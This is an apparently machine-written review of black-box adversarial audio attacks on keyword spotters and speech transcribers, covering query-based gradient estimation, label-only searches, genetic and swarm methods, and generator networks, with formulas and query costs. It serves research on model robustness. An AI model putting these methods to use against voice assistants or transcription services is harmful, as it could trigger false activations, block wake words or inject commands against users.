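# Black-box audio attacks on keyword spotting: estimated gradients and real-time generator networks

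## How keyword spotting works and what an attacker can see

Keyword spotting (KWS) detects words from a small fixed set in spoken audio, usually on the device that picks up the sound. Its best-known use is detecting the wake word ("Alexa", "Hey Siri") that makes a voice assistant start listening for a request. A voice-controlled lamp may need only "on" and "off". Present-day spotters are small neural networks. Like other neural networks, they can be made to give a different answer by adding a faint, specially computed sound to a recording, even though a person still recognises the same word. Such attacks are easiest for someone who has the network's parameters, but black-box attacks don't require them.

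*Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) explains that devices detect wake words locally because constantly streaming audio from every microphone to a server would cost too much, create privacy risks and make the response depend on the network. The spotter has to be small because it runs all the time on a phone or speaker with little power to spare. *Hello Edge* (Zhang, Suda and colleagues, 2017) presents spotters for microcontrollers, cheap chips with tens to a few hundred kilobytes of memory. The one installed on a microcontroller occupied about 70 KB and took 12 milliseconds per decision. An assistant passes audio to a larger speech recogniser, often on a server, only after the spotter fires. The recogniser may then check the wake word again.

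### From sound to label

A one-second clip sampled at 16 kHz contains 16,000 numbers, each a reading of the microphone signal. Programs commonly rescale these numbers to lie between −1 and 1. The spotter first cuts the clip into short overlapping frames. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, each frame lasts 40 ms (640 numbers) and a new one starts every 20 ms, so one second yields (1000 − 40)/20 + 1 = 49 frames.

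Each frame then becomes a short list of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). A Fourier transform measures how much energy the frame has at each frequency. A bank of filters adds up that energy in bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. This spacing, called the mel scale, follows human pitch perception. The spotter takes the logarithm of each band's energy, and a discrete cosine transform converts these logarithms into coefficients that describe the overall shape of the spectrum. With 40 coefficients per frame, the clip is a grid of 49 × 40 = 1,960 numbers. Many spotters skip the cosine transform and use the log energies directly (log-Mel features). López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting*, report that this works as well or better, because neural networks can use the correlations that the cosine transform removes.

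Feature extraction loses information. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, point out that different sounds can produce the same or similar features, which gives an attacker room to alter the sound. But an attacker can change only the waveform, so any alteration must still be made to its 16,000 samples.

The network processes the grid much like a small greyscale image. In a convolutional network (CNN), small filters slide over the grid and respond to local patterns. Later layers combine those patterns, and the last layer produces one number per label. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. For a clip of "left", the output might be 0.8 for "left", with the other 0.2 split among "right", other speech and silence.

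To classify a single clip, a keyword spotter picks the label with the highest probability. A smart speaker receives a continuous stream, so it evaluates successive windows of sound, averages the probabilities over time, and reports a keyword when the average passes a threshold. It then usually blocks further detections for a moment so that it doesn't count one utterance twice. A lower threshold misses fewer keywords but causes more false activations.

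Much research scores single clips because the experiment is simpler than testing on a continuous stream. Warden reports 88.2% accuracy for a baseline model on clips, but on a ten-minute stream the same model matched only 49% of the words, 46% with the right label and 3% with a wrong one. López-Espejo and colleagues find that spotters that do well on clips tend to do well on streams too. An attack that works on clips may still fail on a stream, because a perturbation that flips the prediction for one window must also survive averaging with the neighbouring windows.

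### The recordings and the target models

Nearly all the models below were trained on the Google Speech Commands dataset. Warden collected it from volunteers who spoke single words into their own phones and laptops, so the clips contain ordinary background noise. The first version (2017) has 64,727 clips of 30 words from 1,881 speakers; the second (2018) has 105,829 clips of 35 words from 2,618 speakers. Each clip lasts a second or less. The usual test has twelve labels: "yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop" and "go", plus "unknown word" and "silence". The dataset is free to use, and researchers can attack a spotter trained on it without asking any manufacturer.

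The CNN that Tara Sainath and Carolina Parada published in 2015 remains a common target. Xie, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model*, chose it because many earlier attack studies had used it. Their copy, trained on ten commands, classified 89.2% of test clips correctly. *Hello Edge* provides more targets, from fully connected networks to recurrent ones. The best of them, DS-CNN, splits each convolution into a separate filter per channel and a step that mixes the channels with little computation. Bartoli, Bondini and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Efficiency in Keyword Spotting*, still include DS-CNN, with MFCC features, in their comparison of keyword spotters for microcontrollers.

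Newer designs get more accuracy from fewer parameters or from a different architecture. BC-ResNet, introduced in *Broadcasted Residual Learning for Efficient Keyword Spotting* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2021), averages its features over frequency, does most of its computation along the time axis alone, and copies the result across all frequencies. *Noise-Robust Hearing Aid Voice Control* (2024) adopts it for hearing aids. The Keyword Transformer, introduced in *Keyword Transformer* (Berg, O'Connor and Cruz, 2021), replaces convolution with self-attention, which weighs each of 98 time windows against all the others. *Time Shuffle* (Deng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a recent attack study, targets both models.

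| Model | Size | Accuracy, version 1 | Accuracy, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sainath-Parada CNN, as trained for *Hello Edge* | 556 KB | 90.7% | not given |
| DS-CNN, largest | 498 KB | 95.4% | not given |
| BC-ResNet, smallest | 9,200 parameters | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| BC-ResNet, largest | 321,000 parameters | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Keyword Transformer, largest | 5.4 million parameters | 97.5% | 98.6% |

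The model in the top row is wrong on about one clip in ten even without an attack. We can't tell from accuracy on clean speech whether an attack that succeeds on this model would also succeed on the models further down.

### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gives a wrong answer. Write x for the clip, y for its true label and C(x) for the label with the highest probability. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a second list of 16,000 numbers to add to the first, under the condition that no sample changes by more than a bound ε:

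|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label:

C(x + δ) ≠ y

A targeted attack must produce one label t, different from y, that the attacker chose beforehand:

C(x + δ) = t

To search for δ, the attacker needs a quantity that changes gradually, because the label changes abruptly. Attackers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of a label's probability. An untargeted attack, such as the one by Deng and colleagues, raises this loss for the true label, while a targeted attack lowers it for t.

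In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked a system that transcribes whole sentences. They considered untargeted attacks mostly uninteresting there, because a misspelled word in a transcript helps nobody. Untargeted attacks matter more in keyword spotting. If the wake word is classified as "unknown word", the device does not respond, and Chen and colleagues list preventing a user from waking a device among the possible aims of an attack. An attack can also cause a false activation, where the assistant wakes when nobody called it and may send what it records to a server, or a wrong command, where "off" becomes "on". Forcing a particular wrong command on a spotter with a dozen labels requires a targeted attack. A wake-word detector that only separates "keyword" from "everything else" has one wrong label per input, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same for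 such a detector.

Keyword spotters make both kinds of error without any attacker. *GraphemeAug* (Zhang, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Okay, poodle", which can set off a detector for "Okay, Google". The paper also calls such near-misses adversarial examples, but they are different utterances that a listener can tell apart from the keyword, and they involve no perturbation or bound ε.

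Two rates measure how often an attack works. The success rate is the share of attempts that yield the attacker's chosen label, and the fooling rate is the share that yield any wrong label. If an attacker perturbs 100 clips of "yes" to get the label "no", and the model labels 70 of them "no" and another 15 "go" or "up", the success rate is 70% and the fooling rate is 85%. The fooling rate should be compared with the model's error rate on unperturbed clips. The 89.2% model above mislabels almost 11% of these, so a fooling rate of 11% would be no evidence of an attack unless the experimenters had excluded the clips it already mislabels.

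### Decibels and what people hear

Papers state the loudness of a perturbation relative to the speech, in decibels. Xie and colleagues use the ratio of the two peaks:

D = 20 · log₁₀(max δ / max x)

With a peak perturbation of 0.03 and a speech peak of 1, the ratio is 0.03, its logarithm is −1.52, and D is about −30 dB. A more negative D means a quieter perturbation relative to the speech, and halving the perturbation's peak lowers D by another 6 dB. On a soft recording with a peak of 0.1, the same perturbation gives a D of about −10 dB, so ε alone does not determine the relative loudness. Carlini and Wagner compare −31 dB to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

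The decibel figure doesn't show whether a listener would notice the noise, because it depends only on two peak values. A single click of height 0.03 and a full second of hiss at the same height both come out at −30 dB, though the hiss carries far more energy. A short word also leaves near-silence before and after it in the clip, where nothing covers the noise. Frequency matters as well, because a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in pitch, which is called auditory masking. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) found that people could easily identify the perturbations of earlier targeted attacks on speech recognition, and used masking to shape their own.

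Listening tests are better evidence, but what they show depends on the question listeners were asked. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, report that added noise did not change how 89% of listeners perceived the clip, but a listener can recognise the same word and still hear a hiss behind it. *SirenAttack* (2019) tests the two separately: participants first chose which of ten commands they had heard, then said whether anything sounded abnormal. They took the test online, using their own equipment. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that a claim of imperceptibility requires testing in a sound-proof chamber with controlled headphones, and from its own online test it claims only that the altered audio remains plausible. If a paper calls a perturbation imperceptible based on ε alone, it is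 safer to describe the perturbation as quiet.

### Levels of access

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate how a tiny change in each of the 16,000 samples would change each probability. Carlini and Wagner did this for the transcription system they attacked, calculating back through both the network and the feature extraction. A black-box attacker does not have the parameters and at most sees the model's outputs, which vary in how much information they give.

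Under score-based access, each query (one input sent to the target model and the answer received) returns the probabilities of the labels. If the attacker wants the model to hear "no" and a trial change raises that label's probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the attacker knows the change helped, even though the winning label is still "yes". From many such comparisons, the attacker can estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute. Decision-only access returns just the winning label, so the same change has no visible effect. The attacker then gets useful information only near the boundary between two labels.

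Some attackers cannot query the target at all. They train or obtain a substitute model, make adversarial examples that fool it, and hope that these also fool the target, an effect called transfer. Deng and colleagues regard transfer attacks as the more practical kind of black-box attack because they need less contact with the target and cost less.

A voice assistant at home reveals less than an attacker would see in most of these categories. The attacker learns only whether it wakes, a decision-only answer about a single keyword, after averaging and a threshold. Each query also takes as long as the sound lasts. At 12 milliseconds per decision, the *Hello Edge* chip could process 10,000 clips as files in two minutes, but playing them aloud would take nearly three hours. Score-based results apply to a service that returns probabilities, or to an attacker who can run the device's model but not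 read its parameters. The second case is arguably narrow.

### Three meanings of "real-time"

Attack papers use "real-time" to mean computing quickly, acting before the speaker has finished, or working over the air (through a loudspeaker and a microphone). An attack on someone talking to a smart speaker needs all three, but a method can easily have one without the others.

Xie and colleagues report that methods that refine a perturbation step by step take seconds or even hours for each recording. They replace these methods with a generator, a neural network trained to turn a recording into a perturbation in one forward pass.

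A generator that needs the whole word as input cannot attack live speech, however fast it runs, because the word has already reached the microphone before the generator can produce a perturbation. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their own generator to recorded or replayed speech. To attack live speech, an attacker must either prepare a universal perturbation, which is one fixed sound that works on many utterances, or predict the rest of the word from its beginning.

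Chen and colleagues describe how a perturbation played over the air weakens with distance, reflects off walls and furniture, and mixes with room noise. Carlini and Wagner fed files directly into the model, so their attack did not face these effects. A year later, Qin and colleagues wrote that existing targeted attacks on speech recognition did not work when played over the air. Their own perturbations withstood simulated room distortions, which they presented as progress towards an attack in a real room.

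## Finding a perturbation by querying the model

Estimating a gradient from queries alone is called gradient approximation, or zeroth-order estimation, because it uses only a function's values, not its derivatives. Speech attacks adopted the method from attacks on image classifiers, and the most careful measurements of how many queries it needs still come from work on images.

### One sample at a time

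The attacker needs a single number to push down. For a targeted attack on label t, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, compare the log-probability of t with that of its strongest rival:

f(x) = max log Pᵢ(x) − log Pₜ(x)

Here Pᵢ(x) is the probability of label i, and the maximum is taken over all labels except t. The value of f is positive while another label is more probable than t, and reaches zero when t matches the most probable of the other labels. If a clip gets 0.80 for "yes" and 0.02 for the target "no", f is 3.69. Changing these probabilities to 0.79 and 0.03 lowers f to 3.27. The logarithm helps because trained networks often give nearly all the probability to one label, which makes changes in the others hard to see. In one ZOO experiment the target label started at 0.0006%, so even a useful change would hardly show in the raw probability.

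To find how f depends on sample i, the attacker sends the clip twice, once with that sample raised by a small step h and once with it lowered by h:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. The error of this symmetric difference formula shrinks in proportion to h², so halving h cuts the error to a quarter. A one-sided difference, [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)] / h, needs only one new query per sample, but its error shrinks in proportion to h.

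At two queries per sample, estimating one full gradient for a one-second clip takes 32,000 queries. On the microcontroller from *Hello Edge*, which needs 12 milliseconds per decision, that takes 6.4 minutes. A gradient-descent attack typically needs hundreds of steps, each with a new gradient, and even one hundred steps would take more than ten hours.

ZOO therefore estimates only part of the gradient at a time. It picks 128 inputs at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, adjusts only those inputs, and repeats. The adjustment uses ADAM, a standard optimiser that scales each step by running averages of past gradients. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues reached the chosen label in 98.9% of attempts, taking 1.62 minutes per attempt. The white-box attack that ZOO imitates reached 100% in 0.53 minutes. Large inputs were much harder to attack.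 In a deliberately difficult test on an image classifier with 268,203 inputs, ZOO took 20,000 rounds (5.1 million queries) and about 260 minutes to get an image of a bagel classified as a grand piano.

The step h must be small enough that the slope barely changes across it, but large enough that the difference in f isn't lost to rounding. ZOO uses h = 0.0001 on images with pixel values rescaled to lie near zero. A 16-bit audio file stores samples in steps of 1/32,768, about 0.00003, so the same h would be only about three steps, and a change of less than half a step would leave the file unchanged. The difference can also be lost if a service rounds its probabilities to a few decimals, because changing one sample out of 16,000 rarely changes a probability enough to show. The estimate doesn't have to be precise, though. Chen and colleagues point out that a well-known white-box attack works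 using only the sign of each slope.

### Random directions

Instead of changing one sample, the attacker can change all of them at once in a random pattern. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, use this estimator:

g = b · [f(x + βu) − f(x)] / β · u

The direction u is a random vector of length 1 with d entries, one for each audio sample. The step size is β, and b is a scaling factor. The fraction measures how fast f rises along u, and multiplying it by u gives a vector with d entries. Each direction requires one query, plus one query for f(x) that all directions share.

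A clip of two samples illustrates the method. Let x = (0.5, 0.2), and let the loss be f(x) = 4x₁² + 3x₂, a formula hidden from the attacker. The true gradient at x is (4, 3). With h = 0.1, the symmetric formula takes four queries. They return 2.04 and 1.24 for the first sample and 1.90 and 1.30 for the second, so the estimates are (2.04 − 1.24)/0.2 = 4 and (1.90 − 1.30)/0.2 = 3, which equal the true gradient.

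To illustrate the random estimator, we use f(x) = 1.60, β = 0.1 and b = d = 2. If the first draw is u = (0.6, 0.8), the query at (0.56, 0.28) returns 2.0944, so f rises at a rate of 4.944 along u, and the estimate is 2 × 4.944 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.93, 7.91). This estimate is too long and points too far towards the second sample, but a small step in the opposite direction would still lower the loss. A second draw, u = (0.8, −0.6), returns 1.7656 and gives (2.65, −1.99). The average of the two estimates is (4.29, 2.96). With β = 0.01, the same draws average to (4.03, 3.00), because the curvature of the x₁² term causes less error over a shorter step.

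Two perpendicular directions span every possible perturbation of a two-sample clip but only a tiny fraction of those of a real clip, so the estimate there varies greatly from draw to draw. With b = d and a small β, the estimate is right on average, but its expected squared error after averaging q directions is (d − 1)/q times the squared length of the gradient. For a clip of d = 16,000 samples, that factor is 15,999 with one direction and about 160 with a hundred.

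Tu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the expected squared error for any choice of b:

4 · [b²/d² + b²/(dq) + (b − d)²/d²] · ‖∇f‖² + (2q + 1)/q · b²β²L²

‖∇f‖ is the length of the true gradient, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. The last term comes from the step size and shrinks with β², so they set β = 1/d. Setting b = d makes the bracket 1 + d/q, which is very large when q is small. The bracket is smallest at b = dq/(2q + d), which is close to q when q is small and reduces the bracket to about 1. The improvement is smaller than it looks, since an estimate of all zeros would have a squared error of ‖∇f‖². A smaller b shortens the estimate without improving its direction.

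How well an estimate is aimed depends on q and d. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For a smooth loss and a small β, it comes to roughly √(q/(q + d)), which gives the following values for a clip of 16,000 samples:

| Directions averaged | Queries | Typical cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.008 |
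| 100 | 101 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.24 |
| 16,000 | 16,001 | 0.71 |

Changing 128 single samples, as ZOO does, gives about the same cosine as using 128 random directions, so AutoZOOM probably uses fewer queries mostly because it steps more often. It starts with q = 1 and takes a step after every two queries, while ZOO takes one step per 256. AutoZOOM's individual steps are poor, but their errors partly average out, and ADAM's running averages help with that. Once the attack has reached the target label, AutoZOOM raises q to make the perturbation quieter. On images, the benefit levelled off at q = 4.

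The step size β needs more care in audio. With d = 16,000, the rule β = 1/d changes a typical sample by about 0.0000005, far less than the smallest change a 16-bit file can store. An attacker who has to submit 16-bit files would need a β of about 0.004, some sixty times larger, to change a typical sample by one storage step.

### A smaller space to search

According to theory for this kind of search, the error remaining after T steps is proportional to √(d/T), where d is the number of inputs. Ten times as many inputs therefore require about ten times as many steps to reach the same error. AutoZOOM's other saving comes from reducing d. The attacker searches over a short list of numbers z, which a fixed function R expands into a full-size perturbation, δ = R(z). All random directions and updates apply to z.

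R can be a resizer that stretches a small image to full size by interpolation, or the expanding half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and expands it again. The attacker trains the autoencoder on unlabelled examples, which takes no queries. Tu and colleagues expect the expanding half to produce perturbations that follow the shapes found in real data.

They counted the average number of queries until the first targeted success on three image sets:

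| Image set | Numbers per image | ZOO | AutoZOOM, resizer | AutoZOOM, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 13,325 | 612 | 510 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10,015 | 624 | 259 |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | 2,226,405 | 14,229 | 13,525 |

In this comparison, ZOO also used a resizer to search the reduced space, so the drop from the third column to the fourth is due to the random directions and the more frequent steps. In a separate test, Tu and colleagues switched off the reduction and found that it had saved 35–40% of the queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at least 95% on ImageNet, where the full-size search did not succeed within 200,000 queries. A one-second clip has 16,000 numbers, which puts it between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in size. AutoZOOM's search is faster than ZOO's, but its first successful perturbations on ImageNet were about three times as large.

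The resizer doesn't carry over to sound as easily. If R stretches 1,000 numbers over one second, the perturbation can contain little above 500 Hz, because a signal needs at least two samples per cycle. Much of what distinguishes spoken words is above that frequency. An autoencoder trained on speech doesn't have this restriction, and the attacker could train one on the freely available Speech Commands clips.

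### When only the label comes back

Under decision-only access, these formulas return zero nearly everywhere, because a small change to the clip rarely alters the winning label.

The usual remedy is to measure a distance instead of a score. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Black-Box Speech Adversarial Attack Method Based on Enhanced Neural Predictors*, define for each direction θ how far the attacker must go before the answer changes. In the notation for labels:

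g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which C(x + λ·θ/‖θ‖) ≠ y

Although the label changes abruptly, this distance changes gradually as θ turns, so the attacker can estimate its slopes in the same way as before. To find each value of g, the attacker moves outwards in coarse steps until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the last interval. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within a thousandth of a step, so each value takes a dozen or more queries, whereas a score takes one.

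A targeted attack can start with a recording that already has the wanted label, such as a real "no", and move it towards the original "yes" while keeping the "no" label. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), which works on images, the first effective attack of this type made a random walk along the decision boundary, and later ones estimated gradients there and needed fewer queries. The paper also argues against counting all queries equally. An earlier attack that tries to avoid the queries most likely to attract attention makes about ten million other queries for every thousand of those.

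A search that starts from a clip already classified as the target label uses its queries to make that clip more similar to the original. *MixedTruth* (2026) measured this on a detector of synthetic speech, using the label-only HopSkipJump attack. With 100 queries, nearly every input reached the target label, but only 0.13% of the resulting clips met the study's validity conditions, which include keeping the spoken content and the speaker's identity. With 5,000 queries, 9.75% met them. The task differs from keyword spotting, but the same caution applies to any label-only success rate reported without a limit on distortion.

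Commercial transcription services add a further obstacle because they can return no text at all. In *PhantomSound*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) mixed recordings of "stop" and "backward", and Google's speech-to-text service returned nothing for the mixture. An image classifier given a blend of a cat and a dog still labels it as one or the other, so the attacker can follow the boundary between the two classes. With the speech service, the two words are separated by a range of mixtures that produce no transcription. Guo and colleagues instead search over short phoneme-like sounds and report about 300 queries (5 minutes) for an untargeted attack and 1,500 (25 minutes) for a targeted one. An earlier label-only attack, Occam, needed around 10,000 queries according to *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), a paper on speaker recognition. A keyword spotter always returns a label, but "unknown word"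 may well fill the gap between two keywords, which would make a targeted search harder than an untargeted one for a similar reason.

### The first searches on speech, 2018 and 2019

Most of the earliest black-box attacks on spoken words did not use gradients. They have since been superseded, and later papers use them as baselines, but two of them still provide the most direct measurements of per-clip search on keyword spotters.

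Alzantot and colleagues attacked the Sainath-Parada CNN with access to its scores. They ruled out gradient methods because they believed that no efficient way existed to calculate a gradient through the feature extraction, which Carlini and Wagner did that same year. Their alternative was a genetic algorithm, and it works as follows:

1. Make a population of copies of the clip, each with random noise in a random subset of its samples.
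2. Query the model with every copy, and score each by the probability of the target label.
3. Stop if the best copy already gets the target label.
4. Otherwise pick pairs of copies, favouring those with high scores, and mix the samples of each pair into a "child".
5. Add a little random noise to some of the children, and return to step 2 with them as the new population.

They took 500 clips and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine other commands, for a total of 4,500 attempts. Within the limit of 500 generations, 87% of the attempts succeeded, and the median time was 37 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card. Untargeted attacks always succeeded. The noise stayed within the lowest 8 of each sample's 16 bits, so no sample changed by more than 255 out of 32,768, about −42 dB relative to the loudest sound the file can hold. In the listening test with 23 participants,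 0.6% of the answers named the attacker's target word. The paper gives times but no query count. Each generation takes one query per member of the population, and the population size appears only in the published code.

*SirenAttack* replaced breeding with a particle swarm. It keeps 25 candidate perturbations ("particles"), and each one moves through the space of possible perturbations at its own velocity. At every move, the velocity v of a particle at position p changes like this:

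v ← w·v + c₁r₁·(own best − p) + c₂r₂·(swarm's best − p)

The particle thus moves towards the best position it has found and the best that any particle has found. The factors r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and c₁ and c₂ are both 1.4961. The inertia w falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the swarm searches widely at first and more locally later. The attack judges positions by a loss modelled on ZOO's, the gap between the scores of the target label and the highest-scoring other label. After each round, it keeps the best particle as a seed for the next.

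The experiment used 2,000 Speech Commands clips, with nine targets for each, and seven models: the Sainath-Parada CNN and six larger networks adapted from image recognition. It measured distortion by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech relative to that of the perturbation, in decibels. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. At 20 dB the perturbation has 1% of the speech's power, and at 14 dB it has 4%.

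| Target model | Accuracy without attack | Success rate | SNR | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sainath-Parada CNN | 96.1% | 95.3% | 22.4 dB | 101 s |
| ResNeXt | 94.3% | 90.1% | 17.0 dB | 318 s |
| WideResNet18 | 90.8% | 89.3% | 17.6 dB | 368 s |
| VGG19 | 91.4% | 88.1% | 18.2 dB | 332 s |
| ResNet18 | 92.1% | 87.4% | 15.9 dB | 340 s |
| DenseNet | 94.9% | 86.9% | 15.3 dB | 458 s |
| DPN-92 | 95.2% | 83.6% | 14.0 dB | 463 s |

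The small CNN was the easiest and quickest model to attack, so results on this popular model probably overstate how well an attack works. The larger networks took three to five times as long and needed louder noise. *SirenAttack* cites 20 dB as the recording industry's threshold for imperceptible noise, and only the perturbations for the CNN reach it. In a listening test, 200 people heard clips altered with these perturbations. They recognised the original word in 92.0% of the altered clips, against 93.5% of the clean ones, and never heard the attacker's word. But 38.5% of them called the altered clips "a little noisy" and another 10.5% called them noisy.

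The number of iterations also depended on the direction of the change. Turning "yes" into "stop" could take 10 iterations, while the reverse took 160. With 100 rounds against the CNN, tightening the noise limit from 1,000 to 100 per sample lowered the success rate only from 90% to 82%.

*SirenAttack* reports attack times rather than query counts. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* gives a figure of about 7,500 queries for the attack, which equals 25 particles times the limit of 300 rounds. But each round can move the whole swarm up to 30 times, which would make the maximum 225,000 queries. The average over successful attacks must be well below that maximum, though 7,500 may be too low for the harder models.

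Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, attacked full transcription instead of keyword spotting. Their attack used the scores that the target network, DeepSpeech, outputs for every letter 50 times per second. A commercial service that returns only text would not supply these scores. The search began with a genetic algorithm, modified to keep only added noise above 7 kHz, where hearing is less sensitive, and to raise the mutation rate whenever progress stalled.

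Once the transcript was within two letters of the target phrase, they switched to gradient estimation because they judged random mutation wasteful when only a few places in the clip still needed to change. They calculated that one full gradient of a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries, even with the one-sided formula. So they estimated the slope at 100 randomly chosen audio samples per round, much as ZOO does.

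After at most 3,000 generations, 35 of 100 recordings produced exactly the two-word phrase the attackers picked at random, and the average transcript was 2.3 letters away from it. The altered clips had an average correlation of 94.6% with the originals. If the noise is unrelated to the speech, this corresponds to an SNR of about 9 dB, well below the figures for *SirenAttack*. The lower success rate is expected because a transcriber can output millions of phrases and a keyword spotter about a dozen labels.

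### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

The newer attacks that work on one recording at a time mostly assume less access to the model than the early ones, and they target transcription or other speech tasks, not keyword spotting. Their results show what a search can do with only the final output, but they don't carry over directly to a model with twelve labels.

G, Govindarajulu and Shah (2025), in *Decoding Deception*, adapted ZOO to attack Whisper, OpenAI's open transcription model, using only its transcripts. Without probabilities to compare, they converted the original and current transcripts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and used the similarity of the two lists as the score. The attack is untargeted and counts as successful once half the words are wrong. It always succeeded, for example by turning "He knows them both" into "He lives in the gulf", but they don't report how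 many queries it needed. The SNR was only 1.5 to 4 dB, and at 3 dB the noise has half the power of the speech. With access to Whisper's gradients, they made 65% of the words wrong at about 15 dB. The likely reason for the gap is that slightly changing a single audio sample hardly ever alters the transcript, so most of the estimated slopes are zero.

Zhang and colleagues report much quieter perturbations with the same kind of access. They query the target, a transcription model from the SpeechBrain toolkit, to measure the distance g(θ) introduced above in a number of directions, and train a small network to predict it in new directions. Because they have full access to this network, they can calculate its gradient and look for the most promising direction without further queries. They then check that direction on the target, add the result to the training data, and repeat.

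Their success rate was 96.9% at an average SNR of 32.5 dB, but they counted any change to the transcript as a success, such as "whale" for "well". They report an average correlation of 97.3% between altered and original clips. Noise at 32.5 dB would leave the correlation above 99.9%, so some clips must have been far noisier than the average SNR suggests. For three competing methods, they report between 551 and 694 queries to reduce the perturbation to a size of 0.01 and between 4,570 and 4,880 to reduce it to 0.001, so most of the queries go into making a working perturbation quieter. Their own method needed 7% fewer queries on average.

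### What a search costs per clip

| Attack | Target | What the attacker sees | Cost per clip | Result | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | Keyword CNN | Label scores | 37 s (median) | 87%, targeted | Lowest 8 of 16 bits |
| *SirenAttack* | Seven keyword models | Label scores | 101–463 s (average) | 84–95%, targeted | SNR 14–22 dB |
| Taori and colleagues | DeepSpeech transcription | Letter scores | Up to 3,000 generations | 35%, exact phrase | Correlation 94.6% |
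| Guo and colleagues | Commercial transcription | Text only | 300 queries untargeted, 1,500 targeted | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| G and colleagues | Whisper transcription | Text only | Not given | Half the words wrong | SNR 1.5–4 dB |
| Zhang and colleagues | SpeechBrain transcription | Text only | Hundreds to thousands of queries | 96.9%, any change | SNR 32.5 dB |

Finding a targeted perturbation for a keyword spotter took between half a minute and eight minutes per clip. Those times come from graphics cards of 2018 and earlier, and current hardware would shorten them. Faster hardware doesn't reduce the number of queries, which is the main constraint when the target is a paid service, a service that limits queries, or a physical device. For example, playing 7,500 one-second clips to a device takes over two hours.

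The attacker can't save much time by sending all the queries at once, because each round depends on the answers to the last. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* does describe an attack on face recognition that prepares all its queries in advance and needs only 100 similarity scores. The searches on spoken words can't do this, and they also reuse nothing from one recording to the next. At *SirenAttack*'s fastest average, a thousand clips would take 28 hours, even if they all contained the same word and had the same target. An attacker who instead uses the estimated gradients to train a generator makes the queries only once, during training.

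## Generator networks that make a perturbation in one pass

A search that starts over for every clip solves nearly the same problem each time, because the target model and the limit on the perturbation stay the same. The solutions should therefore have a lot in common. A generator learns these common patterns once, during training. The first generators of this kind required full access to the target model's parameters.

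### Paying for the search once

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes the general method, which spreads the cost of optimisation over many cases. Let f(δ; x) measure how badly a perturbation δ works on clip x. A search solves a separate problem for each clip:

find the δ that minimises f(δ; x)

A generator G with parameters θ replaces all of these with one problem, which the attacker solves in training:

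find the θ that minimises the average of f(G(x); x) over the training clips

During training, f scores whatever the generator produces, so the attacker doesn't have to supply finished perturbations for the generator to imitate. The drawback is that a trained generator no longer uses f, so it makes one attempt without checking whether the label changed, while a search can continue until it does.

In an example unrelated to attacks, Amos reports that a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of 1,024 problems that took 8 seconds to solve from scratch. Amos also writes that such networks tend to work best when each solution consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A perturbation for a one-second clip has 16,000, so it wasn't obvious that the method would work on speech.

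Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, used generator networks to attack image classifiers. They trained ten, one for each digit they wanted the classifier to output. One of their designs succeeded in 69.1% of attempts when trained with a strong penalty on changes to the image. Reducing the penalty to a tenth raised the success rate to 95.9%, but the digits looked less like the originals.

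In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) added a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell altered images from real ones. The generator has to fool both the classifier and the discriminator. On MNIST, this raised the success rate from 86.2% with a plain penalty on the size of the perturbation to 98.3%. The generator produced 1,000 adversarial images in less than 0.01 seconds, whereas optimising each image separately took more than three hours. Xiao and colleagues call their setting "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the target's parameters during training but no access to the target afterwards.

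### How FAPG turns a clip into a perturbation

Xie and colleagues built a generator for audio called FAPG (fast audio adversarial perturbation generator). Its network is a smaller version of Wave-U-Net, which Stoller, Ewert and Dixon (2018) designed to separate a singer's voice from the accompaniment. Wave-U-Net takes a waveform and returns waveforms of the same length, which suits an attacker who needs one number to add to each audio sample.

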